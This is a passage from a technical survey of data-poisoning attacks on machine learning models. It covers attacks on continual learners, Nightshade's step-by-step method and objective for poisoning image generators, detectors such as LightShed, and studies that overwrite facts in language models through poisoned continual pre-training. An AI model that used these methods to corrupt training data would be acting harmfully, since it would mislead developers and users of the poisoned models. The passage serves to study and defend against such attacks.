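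The main negative result is that a regularised learner can't be guaranteed to reach zero excess risk against frequent shifted attacks, or against frequent non-shifted attacks with an unbounded budget. The proof needs only one parameter. Suppose that every task gives a noisy measurement $y_t$ of the same true value $w^*$. The update is then a weighted average of the old estimate and the new measurement,

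$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\delta_t),$$

where $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the stiffness of the penalty. If the attacker adds the same amount $d$ to every measurement, the expected error $m_T=\mathbb{E}[w_T-w^*]$ after $T$ tasks is

$$m_T=d+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(m_0-d).$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the learner's final error is exactly $d$. Otherwise, the learner keeps some of its initial error even without an attack. With a true value of 2 and a shift of 4, a learner that follows its data ends at 6. It would also end at 6 with clean data and a true value of 6, and no choice of penalty lets it distinguish the two cases.

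Against non-shifted attacks, the learner's best option is to average its measurements. Averaging $T$ independent measurements whose noise has variance $M$ leaves a variance of at least $M/T$. If the attacker can raise $M$ in proportion to $T$, the error never disappears.

The result shows only that some problems exist for which no regularised learner has a guarantee, and it doesn't cover learners with other defences, such as stored samples. The guarantee it rules out is zero excess risk, which is a demanding standard. Under a small constant shift, the learner's final error is also small, so failing to meet that standard may be harmless in practice. The example doesn't involve catastrophic forgetting either, because every task has the same correct answer and the learner has no different, older skill to lose. The paper argues that if a guarantee is impossible in such a simple case, there can't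 be a general one for harder cases.

### The two defences

For rare attacks of any size, the paper proposes task-to-task verification, which rejects suspicious updates. A large change in the weights isn't enough to identify an attack, because honest tasks can cause one too. If the true value is 2 and an undetected attack has pulled the estimate to 6, the next honest task will pull it sharply back towards 2. The defence therefore combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of the model's earlier state. If the resulting score is unusually high, it discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which task was poisoned.

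In a linear model, the excess risk with this defence is at most of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon\,T},$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of a false alarm somewhere in the sequence. Twice as many poisoned tasks make the bound four times as large, and it takes four times as many tasks in total to bring it back down.

The researchers tested the defence on sequences of 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned, and it detected every attack. In one test, they trained a small network from scratch on CIFAR-10. In the other, they used CIFAR-100 and trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. The attacker in that test added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that represented an image. This large constant shift is much cruder than the optimised noise in BrainWash, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the defence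 would catch attackers who try to hide.

The second defence is for frequent attacks with a bounded budget and no consistent direction. When nearly every task is poisoned, filtering would reject almost every update, so the defender instead works out which combinations of parameters the attacker's noise can disturb most and increases the penalty on those combinations. In the linear model, the worst single direction then no longer determines the error. On CIFAR-100, this defence lost less accuracy under attack than ordinary EWC.

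The experiments also included iCaRL, a learner that stores a few real images per class. It withstood rare shifted attacks better than EWC, because the stored images were clean and kept the model from drifting too far. Under frequent noise, it did much worse than the regularised learners, which the researchers attribute to its lack of a penalty on weight changes. So stored images and weight penalties seem to protect against different attacks, and a learner could use both.

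### What changes when the learner has a generator

The guarantees for both defences depend on assumptions that a deep generative model would break. They assume that the learner is a linear model with a squared loss, and that one set of weights is correct in every task. A replay generator is nonlinear and has to imitate different images as the tasks change. If it is a generative adversarial network, it doesn't minimise a fixed loss, because the network it competes with keeps changing. The linear model is justified partly by theory in which the weights of a very large network barely move during training, but when a generator learns a new kind of image, its weights may have to change a lot.

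The guarantees also assume that the attacker corrupts only the labels, not the inputs. But a generator has to learn the images themselves, and attacks like Continual Input-Aware Poisoning alter them. Storage is another obstacle, because the exact form of task-to-task verification stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters. For a small generator with a million parameters, that is 3 trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at four bytes each. The CIFAR-10 test used a cruder approximation, which avoids this storage requirement but not the other problems.

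The most important difference is that the theory treats each task's data as separate. Poison in task 3 changes the model, but the data for task 4 are clean unless the attacker poisons them too. With generative replay, a generator trained on poisoned data adds faulty images to every later update. A single attack therefore becomes, in the theory's terms, a frequent one, and also a shifted one if the faults always push in the same direction. The theory gives no guarantee against frequent shifted attacks.

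This would also make an attack harder to undo. The damage from Continual Input-Aware Poisoning appears only in later updates, so a check on changes in the classifier might miss the poisoned update and then flag the clean ones that follow. Rolling back the flagged updates wouldn't help, because the corrupted generator would spoil the next update as well. The developer would have to identify the task that introduced the poison and replace the generator that learned it, but by then the original data are gone. A regularised learner can also suffer lasting damage, but it has no separate component that keeps producing poisoned data after the attack ends.

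## Poisoned images that make an image generator lose a concept

A text-to-image generator is often the product itself, so an attack on it can harm users directly, for example by giving them a cat when they ask for a dog. Nightshade is a program that lets artists prepare pictures that cause such failures in models trained on them. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents the program as a deterrent. Artists can ask AI companies not to collect their work, but companies can ignore the request, and artists have no reliable way to find out. If unlicensed pictures might damage a model, companies have a reason not to collect them.

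The attacker can add captioned images to the training data but has no other access to the training process. The attacker prepares the images using an openly available text-to-image model as a surrogate. The target task is drawing one *concept*, which can be an object such as a dog or a style such as cubism.

### Few training images show any one concept

To spoil a single concept, an attacker only has to outweigh the training images that show it, and there are surprisingly few of these. Shan and colleagues call this scarcity "concept sparsity". By comparison, poisoning even 1% of a dataset of 600 million images would take 6 million poisoned images.

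In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. "Dragon" appeared with 0.049% of the images and "alien" with 0.0087%, or about 52,000. A picture of a puppy also teaches a model about dogs, but even when images with related words were counted, over 92% of concepts stayed below 0.2%. In a test on 15 objects, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt.

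### How a truthful caption teaches the wrong thing

The obvious attack is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. It works with enough pictures, but a person or an automatic filter can detect the mismatch. Nightshade hides the mismatch in the model's representation of the images.

Stable Diffusion and most other image generators of its time are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses each training image into a numerical code. The diffusion model learns to produce codes that fit a caption, and a decoder turns those codes into pictures. Two pictures can look identical to a person but have very different codes.

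An attack on "dog" with "cat" as the destination has four steps.

1. The attacker collects real photographs of dogs with their captions, keeps the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to "dog", and picks some at random.
2. The attacker asks the surrogate for "a photo of a cat" many times. These pictures are the anchors.
3. The attacker alters each dog photograph slightly, until the surrogate's encoder gives it nearly the same code as one of the anchors.
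4. The attacker puts the altered photographs online with their original captions.

If $x$ is the dog photograph, $x^a$ the anchor and $F$ the encoder, the third step looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\,0\big).$$

The first term pulls the photograph's code towards the cat's. The second term penalises any change above the limit $p$, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person. Each image took an average of 94 seconds on a graphics card.

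When the victim trains on such a photograph, its encoder produces a cat's code while the caption reads "dog", so the model learns to produce cat codes for the word "dog" and the decoder draws a cat. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes Nightshade as a clean-label attack because the caption correctly describes what a person sees. PACOL also keeps its labels correct, but it matches gradients rather than codes as Nightshade does.

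The anchors matter because they show a typical cat as the model draws it, so all the poisoned images push the model in the same direction. Shan and colleagues also tried building the attack with Glaze, an earlier tool that alters pictures to stop people from copying an artist's style. That version needed 800 images per concept, about as many as plain miscaptioning.

### Training from scratch and continued training

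Developers built Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 by continuing to train earlier versions. Unlike training from scratch, continued training can make a model lose something it has already learned. Attacking continued training also seems to require far less poisoned data.

In the experiment with training from scratch, the model learned from a million images, and each target concept had about 2,260 related clean ones. To succeed more than 90% of the time, the attack needed about 45 poisoned images, or about 2% of the number of related clean ones. The number needed rose in proportion to the clean data. The training data for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images includes about 986,000 related images per concept. If the 2% rule still held at that scale, an attacker would need nearly 20,000 poisoned images.

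For continued training, the researchers updated three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, each on a random sample of LAION images with poison added. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 100,000 images, but its appendix gives 50,000. About 100 poisoned images were enough, a poison ratio of 0.1% or 0.2%. The 986,000 earlier images affect the outcome only through the weights they left behind. If related images are as common in the sample as in the original data, the model sees only about 160 clean ones alongside the poison, or about 80 in the smaller sample. The update overwrites earlier learning as in the one-parameter example, but on a much larger scale.

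Shan and colleagues measured success with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. They counted an attack as successful on a picture if CLIP assigned the picture to any concept other than the one in the prompt. Unpoisoned models produced such mismatches less than 8% of the time. With 50 poisoned images per concept, the rate was 70% to 80%. On SDXL, it reached 85% with 100 images and 96% with 200, though another test with 200 gave 91%. Plain miscaptioning needed 750 images to reach 85%.

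These rates are higher than the proportions of the data would suggest. A model that saw 100 poisoned and 160 clean images of a concept and reproduced them faithfully would draw the wrong thing about 38% of the time. The gap is even larger in training from scratch, where 2% poison caused failure in over 90% of cases. Shan and colleagues attribute this to clean pictures of dogs varying so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel, while the poisoned ones reinforce each other. The captions may also strengthen the poison, because they are all about dogs, whereas many clean captions probably mention a dog only in passing.

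The attack works even when the victim's model uses a different encoder from the attacker's surrogate. When the attacker prepared 200 poisoned images on one model and the victim trained another, the success rate was between 72% and 90%. The poisoned model failed on more elaborate prompts, such as "A [dog] in Amazon rainforest", about as often as on simple ones.

After Stable Diffusion 2 was poisoned with 500 images, training it on 200,000 more clean images repaired little of the damage, and it still failed 84% of the time. Only about 330 of those clean images would have shown anything related to the target concept, so the test gives little indication of how quickly a developer could repair the model with images chosen for that purpose.

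The 100 poisoned images must end up in the update itself, so the attacker has to put many more online. If a developer draws 100,000 images at random from a pool of 5 billion, the attacker needs 5 million poisoned pictures of the same concept in the pool to get 100 into the update. The attack is much more realistic if the developer collects new images from a small source, such as a single art site where many users run Nightshade.

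### Damage to related concepts

Poisoning a word also damages words with similar meanings, so a developer would not get around a poisoned "dog" by replacing it with "big puppy" in every prompt. The table shows how often SDXL failed on other concepts after an attack on one. Distance is the distance between the words' representations in the model's text encoder.

| Distance from the target | Concepts | 100 images | 200 images | 300 images |
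| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 200 images, the model failed most of the time on the target and its 18 nearest neighbours. The 1,929 distant concepts serve as a control. After the same update, the model failed on them no more often than a clean model did, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the rest of the table.

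The damage also reached concepts that are far from the target in the text encoder but often occur with it. Shan and colleagues poisoned art styles with 200 images each, then asked SDXL for paintings by artists known for those styles. The prompts named the artist but not the style, and SDXL still got 92% of the paintings wrong. An artist who poisons a style to protect their own work may therefore make the model worse at the styles of others, who may not have wanted that.

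### Attacking many concepts at once

Two attacks on the same model did not interfere with each other. One made the model generate cats when prompted for "dog", and the other made it use an impressionist style when prompted for "fantasy art". A prompt that contained both terms then produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

The whole model got worse when hundreds of concepts were attacked. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen concepts in SDXL with 100 images each, then tested the model on 20,000 general prompts. The alignment score measures how well the pictures fit their prompts. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. The share of poison in the last column is calculated from the two sizes given for the clean sample.

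| Model | Alignment score | FID | Poison in the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 | 15.0 | none |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 | 9% or 17% |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 | 20% or 33% |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 | 33% or 50% |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 | |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL did worse than a generator from 2017, and even its pictures of seashells, which were not a target, were visibly damaged. But this took 25,000 poisoned images, at least a fifth of the update, whereas Nightshade's main advantage is that it needs only a tiny share of the data. The researchers suspect that so many mismatched images and captions disrupt the part of the model that links words to image regions, but they leave the cause to future work. They report no run with an equal number of plainly miscaptioned pictures, so it is unclear how much of the decline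 is specific to Nightshade.

### Has the model forgotten the concept?

A model that draws a cat when asked for a "dog" may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or only the link between that ability and the word. The success rate in the Nightshade tests can't distinguish the two, because it counts any picture that isn't a dog as a success. The same question arises for language models when poison replaces one stated fact with another.

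Some of the evidence suggests that poisoning breaks the connection between a concept's name and its image. Shan and colleagues looked at cross-attention, the part of the model that relates each word to regions of the picture. In a clean model the word "hat" highlighted the shape of a hat, and in a poisoned one it highlighted a banana. The poison also consists entirely of pairs that connect the concept's name to the wrong code, and nothing in it directly penalises drawing a dog under another name.

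Other evidence suggests that the model's ability to draw the concept suffers too. Poisoned models that did produce a dog sometimes gave it six legs. People rated 40% of the supposedly correct pictures as usable when the model was trained on 25 poisoned images, and 20% when it was trained on 50. The flawed pictures could be blends of two concepts, which a model might produce while the word's meaning is partway between them. The decline after hundreds of attacks is harder to explain as renaming, because it affected things whose names nobody had attacked.

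In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) developed tests that could settle the matter. They studied models from which developers had deliberately removed a concept, and distinguished *avoidance*, where the model retains the concept but is steered away from generating it, from *destruction*, where the knowledge is gone. If a prompt for the concept produces a coherent picture of something else, that doesn't show which has happened, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even for a string of random letters. Three of their tests would be easy to apply to a poisoned model.

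- Textual inversion keeps the weights fixed and searches for a new artificial word that makes the model draw the concept.
- Partial completion lets the original model start a picture, here for 10 of 50 steps, and has the altered model finish it.
- Noise probing adds extra noise at each step, so that the model explores pictures it would otherwise avoid.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed object under each test, for three ways of removing it.

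| Removal method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Partial completion | Noise probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE, which edits cross-attention | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| STEREO, which trains against prompts that revive the concept | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent, which lowers the concept's likelihood | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

All three methods appear to work when tested with an ordinary prompt, but most of the knowledge was still there after UCE. The result for gradient ascent suggests that textual inversion doesn't easily teach the model a concept it has lost, even though the search uses example pictures. One test is not enough, because STEREO passes two of the tests and partly fails another.

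Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues ran these tests on a model poisoned with Nightshade. The shift in cross-attention makes Nightshade look more like UCE, so a single attack probably leaves much of the concept in the model but linked to the wrong word. If so, retraining on a small set of correctly captioned dog images should repair the model quickly, much as Zheng and colleagues restored a language model's answers by retraining it on half of the old questions.

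A poisoned generator could pass its error on to a continual learner that used it for generative replay. The generator would supply ordinary pictures of cats labelled "dog", the same kind of unmarked false label that Continual Input-Aware Poisoning aims for.

### The defences that Nightshade's developers tried

Shan and colleagues gave the defender access to the attack method and the surrogate, and poisoned each target concept with 300 images. No defence lowered the attack's success rate by six percentage points or more.

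One filter, which discarded images with an unusually high training loss, removed 47% of the poison and 10% of the clean data. That left 159 of the 300 poisoned images, more than the attack needs. In an update of 100,000 images, the filter would discard about 10,000 clean images to remove 141 poisoned ones. Another filter scored how well each image fits its caption. It caught 89% of plainly miscaptioned images but only 47% of Nightshade's. The scoring model uses a different kind of encoder, and the alteration has little effect on it.

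That also explains why replacing the captions doesn't help. An automatic captioning model usually named the concept a person would see in the altered photographs. Nightshade requires accurate captions, which a better captioner would also provide.

Counting how often each concept appears is worth reconsidering as a way to detect poisoning in small updates. In training from scratch, 300 extra images changed the frequency of most poisoned concepts by less than 30%, a difference that often arises by chance between random samples. In a small update, the same 300 images would nearly triple the frequency of a concept that normally has 160. News and fashion also change how often concepts appear in real updates, so not every jump is an attack, but a developer could use the jumps to decide which concepts to check.

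A developer can also test the finished model. Shan and colleagues measured damage by generating pictures and having CLIP label them, and a developer could do the same for a few thousand common words before and after each update. A failure rate above 80% would be obvious. The developer could then restore the earlier version, but would lose the update. Rare concepts would be harder to protect this way, because the list of test words would have to include them.

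### LightShed and the replies to it

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on poisoned images they made with the protection tools, which anyone can download. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade's images and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, it would usually catch every image in a set of 300 poisoned ones.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the method works. A network learns to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the alteration, $\hat{\delta}$. If the reconstruction has enough entropy, a measure of how much information it contains, the program treats the picture as poisoned. It then subtracts the alteration:

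$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat{\delta}.$$

Subtracting the poison undermines one of the main arguments for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues had argued that even a perfect detector would help artists, because a company that discarded every poisoned image would not train on protected work. LightShed lets the company keep the image and train on it. Its developers say they never meant it for that purpose. The University of Cambridge presents it in a statement as a call for better protection, and LightShed's website offers the code only for research.

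One response is to make the alterations harder to learn. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* takes LightShed's success as a sign that current tools all use a narrow range of regular patterns, and explores more irregular ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed already fails against Mist, another protection tool. In over 85% of comparisons, people preferred results from clean images to those from images that LightShed had treated. This supports the view that a detector trained on known tools may miss new ones.

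In the same paper, participants judged that images processed with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, fit the intended concept better than LightShed's in 87% to 100% of pairs. If a general-purpose model can clean protected images, a new kind of alteration may not protect artists' work for long. But running such a model on hundreds of millions of images would be expensive, which could deter some companies.

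*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), also from Nightshade's developers, points out that image generators now learn from detailed captions written by other AI models. An attacker can alter a picture so that the captioning model describes it wrongly, and the developer's own system then produces the mislabelled pair. The attack worked on commercial captioning models from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time, but this does not show that it damaged a commercial image generator. Wu and colleagues found that defences can work but that attackers can adapt to them. They expect this contest to make training data worse and models more expensive to build, and the added expense may be enough for someone who wants a deterrent.

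### Deployed models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a deployed image generator. Shan and colleagues poisoned only their own copies of models. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, and LightShed's website gives a total of 8.8 million downloads for Nightshade and Glaze together. But download counts don't show how many poisoned pictures are online, or whether any company has trained on enough of them to damage a model.

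Damage may have occurred despite the lack of evidence. A company that found a poisoned update before release would have little reason to announce it, and users who got a bad picture of a rare subject would probably blame the model's general quality. Still, many people would have to poison the same concept for an attack to succeed, and their pictures would have to end up in the same update. They might also need to agree on which wrong concept should replace it. In Shan and colleagues' tests, all the poisoned images for a concept pushed the model towards the same wrong one, and by their reasoning, pictures that pull "dog" towards cats, cars and teapots would partly cancel out.

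### Changing which features appear together

Nightshade makes a model fail visibly on a concept. The attack in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) instead changes how often two features occur together, while leaving each feature in place. It swaps real images for other real images, so no picture is altered or mislabelled.

One example uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. About 42% of the faces are labelled male and 45% have high cheekbones, but only 13% have both features. The attacker replaces images of men without high cheekbones with images of women who also lack them, and replaces the same number of images of women with high cheekbones with images of men who also have them. At full strength, every man in the training data has high cheekbones and hardly any women do, but the dataset is still 42% male and 45% of the faces still have high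 cheekbones.

Two kinds of image generator learned the change. With a generative adversarial network, the correlation between the two features in the generated faces rose from -0.135 to 0.440, and with a diffusion model it rose from -0.063 to 0.161. Each feature was about as common as before, and FID was nearly the same. A developer who checked only image quality and the frequency of single features would miss that the generator had become much less likely to draw certain combinations.

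The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. The full-strength version replaces 58% of the training set. Mohus and colleagues varied the attacker's share for another pair of features and found a statistically significant effect only above about 10%. They trained each generator on the poisoned data from the start, so they didn't show that an update could make an existing model lose a combination it could already generate. As a defence, they propose computing the association between every pair of labelled features and investigating the most extreme. That requires labels for the features the attacker chose, and someone who can tell a planted association from a real one.

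## Overwriting facts in a language model through continual pre-training

A language model can lose a fact, much as an image generator loses the meaning of "dog", if new training text keeps contradicting it. In *Layer of Truth* (2025, revised February 2026), Churina and colleagues used continual pre-training to make language models give false answers to simple questions. They tracked the models' answers during the update and looked for where in the networks false answers replaced true ones.

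The experiment used 52 questions, each with a true answer and a plausible false one. For example, the true and false answers were a puck and a ball for what hockey players hit, a cheetah and a tiger for the fastest land animal, and 2 and 4 for the atomic number of helium. The researchers prepared passages about each question in several styles, including encyclopedia articles, news reports, forum posts and social media captions. A poisoned passage gives the false answer as if it were common knowledge. In one forum post, a hockey coach explains how to handle "the rubber ball". The attacker wants the model to fail on ordinary questions, without a trigger.

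The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models in four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The poison ratio was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, and any remaining passages gave the true answers.

### Comparing two answers

A language model assigns a probability to any possible answer, so researchers can compare two answers without waiting for the model to write one. Churina and colleagues use the log-likelihood difference,

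$$\Delta_{LL}=\log p(a_{\text{true}}\mid q)-\log p(a_{\text{false}}\mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question and $p(a\mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$. If an answer consists of several tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, its log-probability is the sum over those tokens. A positive difference means that the model prefers the true answer.

Here is an example with invented probabilities for the capital of France.

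| Stage | Paris | Marseille | $\Delta_{LL}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| Partway through | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| After the update | 0.15 | 0.45 | -1.10 |

Partway through training, Marseille is ten times as likely as before, but Paris is still the more likely answer. The difference also ignores every other answer. If Paris had a probability of 0.03 and Marseille 0.01, the difference would be positive even though the model would nearly always answer something else. Churina and colleagues also sorted the models' written answers into true, false and ambiguous. The ambiguous group includes evasive, inconsistent and irrelevant answers.

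### How often the false answer won

The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The passage counts are estimates for the 3B model, based on the number of training steps and four passages per step. They assume that each question got an equal share of the true and false passages.

| Poison ratio | False passages per question | True passages per question | False answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
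| 0.1 | about 90 | about 780 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | about 450 | about 450 | 27–33% |
| 0.9 | about 820 | about 90 | above 55% |
| 1.0 | about 890 | 0 | above 55% |

The abstract reports that poisoning of 50–100% flips over 55% of responses, but when half the passages were poisoned, fewer than a third of the answers were false. Most answers were false only when false passages far outnumbered true ones. At a ratio of 0.1, the 3B model gave 64% true answers, 28% ambiguous ones and 8% false ones (only about four of the 52 questions).

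The models also learned the false answers less firmly in Russian. As the English-language poisoning continued, they answered fewer Russian questions correctly, but their errors were more often ambiguous than in English.

### Sudden flips

Models tended to keep preferring the true answer over a long stretch of training and then quickly switch to the false one. Churina and colleagues saw this at low and high poison ratios and in models of different sizes. They compare it, only as an analogy, to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly.

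At a ratio of 1.0, about two thirds of the change in the 3B model's scores happened in the first tenth of the training, by the end of which the model had seen roughly 90 false passages per question. A *logit* is the raw score that a network gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. On average, the true answer's logit was 0.51 higher than the false answer's after 100 steps, 4.78 lower after 1,161 and 7.3 lower after 11,610.

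A model's preferred answer can change more abruptly than the probabilities behind it, because it switches as soon as the false answer becomes more likely than the true one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured the underlying change in models given false capitals for several countries. With 500 false statements per fact, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, the true answer's lead, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15. In the cases that flipped, it had fallen from 16.4 to -0.30. The lead had shrunk by about the same amount in both groups, but a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have counted one group as intact and the other as corrupted. A developer who monitored the lead during an update would detect the damage much earlier than one who checked only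 the answers.

### Where the false answer appears

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes an updated set of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. To find the layer at which the false answer overtakes the true one, Churina and colleagues used the *logit lens*. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question after each layer and fed it directly into the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. They then compared the logits for the first token of each answer.

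In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, the scores of the true and false answers mostly diverged between layers 25 and 36. For the question about the fastest land animal, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" up to about layer 26 in both an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model). In the late checkpoint, "tiger" then overtook "cheetah" and led by 11.5 at the last layer. In the early one, "cheetah" still led by about 4.5 at that layer. The pattern varied between questions, and in one, "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9.

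Churina and colleagues interpret this as the late layers failing to maintain a correct belief that the earlier layers had retrieved. Their averages only weakly support this interpretation. Across all 52 questions, the middle layers on average showed almost no preference for either answer. With only 10% poison, the true answer's lead of 3 to 4 points also appeared in the late layers. So the logit lens may simply not reveal any answer, true or false, until the late layers.

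The hidden states of the clean and poisoned models differed most in the earliest and last layers, and relatively little in the middle ones. The researchers also disabled attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, one at a time. In the 3B model, the heads with the largest effect on the answer were mostly near the top of the network, but in the 0.5B model, the first layer was one of the influential ones. If an attack changes the early layers and its effect becomes visible only in later layers, monitoring or repairing only the late layers could miss the cause.

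### Erased or outcompeted

The false answer could have replaced the true one in the weights, or the true answer could still be there with a lower score. Churina and colleagues used activation patching to test whether they could recover the true answer.

1. They ran a clean version of the model on a question and saved the hidden state at one layer.
2. They ran the poisoned model on the same question and replaced its hidden state at that layer with the saved one.
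3. The remaining layers of the poisoned model finished the calculation, and the researchers checked which answer came out ahead.

Patching restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. It worked best in the upper layers, 29 to 36 in the 3B model and 19 to 24 in the 0.5B model.

This shows that the poisoned model's last layers can still produce the true answer if they receive the right input. It doesn't show that the poisoned model retains the answer, because the input comes from the clean model. Late patches unsurprisingly worked best, since later patches leave less of the poisoned model's computation in place, and a patch after the last layer would replace almost everything that determines the first token of the answer. The researchers also conclude that the strongest false preferences are the hardest to repair, but they report negative correlations, -0.58 and -0.74, between the original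 logit difference and the gain from patching. If a positive difference favours the true answer, as they define it, then patching gained the most where the false preference was strongest.

The recovery test that Zheng and colleagues used to detect spurious forgetting avoids the problem of borrowed knowledge because the answers come from the model's own weights. To apply it to *Layer of Truth*, researchers would retrain a poisoned model on the true answers to 26 of the questions and then ask it the other 26. If the model named the puck correctly without training on any new text about hockey, the poison would have suppressed the fact without erasing it.

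Their high recovery rate may not carry over to poisoned facts. The new training in their experiment didn't contradict anything the model knew, and most of the disruption came from changes in the bottom layers. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that don't use stored data, including generative replay, reached 22% at most. Poisoning changes the facts themselves, so freezing the bottom layers might not help much. But *Layer of Truth* also found changes in the earliest layers, so freezing them is worth testing.

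One result in *Layer of Truth* suggests that a model can retain a fact after its answer flips. When a model first gave "ball" as the answer to the hockey question, the researchers asked the question in ten ways. Five of the responses called the object a ball, four called it a disc, and one was irrelevant. Three of the disc answers described a hard disc, and two of these added that it slides smoothly across the ice, which describes a puck without naming it. The model may have learned some of this from true passages in the update, but the update had clearly not replaced all of the model's information about pucks with information about balls.

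Tian and Rizoiu provide broader evidence with a game called Guess the Capital. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on as many true ones. The game then tests whether a model uses the false fact in a decision.

1. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one.
2. The model answers seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. It doesn't see the board or know that its answers will decide anything.
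3. A fixed rule picks the card that fits the answers best. The set of questions is built so that a single wrong answer can't change the result.

All the percentages in the table are averages over five runs.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False card, after true training | False card, after false training | Correct card, after true training | Correct card, after false training |
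| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Qwen3.5-9B-Base almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, yet the game still ended on the true one 96% of the time. A model that had lost the true capital could hardly do that. For this model at least, training on false capitals seems to have changed the answer to one kind of question while leaving most of the knowledge in place.

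The game's error correction, which lets the false card win only if several answers favour it, does not seem to explain why that card won so rarely. Even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B gave an answer that favoured the false one on only 42.4% of the boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements. That increase is about as large as the one in the game's final choices, and 42.4% is far below the 100% in the direct test.

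More of Gemma's knowledge seems to be damaged. Its accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, while its choice of the false card rose by only 10, so many of its errors were other cities. Tian and Rizoiu explain that a mixture of answers, some consistent with the true capital and some with the false one, can point to a third card. They also found that retraining the model on the truth restored the direct answer but not the decisions that depended on it. A developer who repaired a model this way and then checked only the direct question would think the problem was gone.

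### Damage to other abilities

*Layer of Truth* says in its abstract that the false text overwrites specific facts "without degrading overall performance", but also that it degrades commonsense reasoning. The claim about commonsense reasoning is based on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The table gives average scores over the course of the update, except in the last row.

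| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.529 | 0.579 |
| Poison ratio 0.1 | 0.379 | 0.314 |
| Poison ratio 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.309 |
| Poison ratio 0.9 | 0.396 | 0.319 |
| Poison ratio 1.0 | 0.408 | 0.365 |
| No poison, late in the update | about 0.36 to 0.38 | |

Churina and colleagues conclude that poison caused the damage, but the likelier cause is the update itself, which trained the models for thousands of steps on short passages about 52 facts. They describe the decline in the unpoisoned 3B run as much milder, but by the end of that run the score had dropped by 0.15 to 0.17, at least as much as the average drop in the poisoned runs. Although the unpoisoned model lost the ability more slowly, the damage doesn't increase with the poison ratio, and the fully poisoned models did better than those with only 10% poison. They report no unpoisoned run for the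 7B model.

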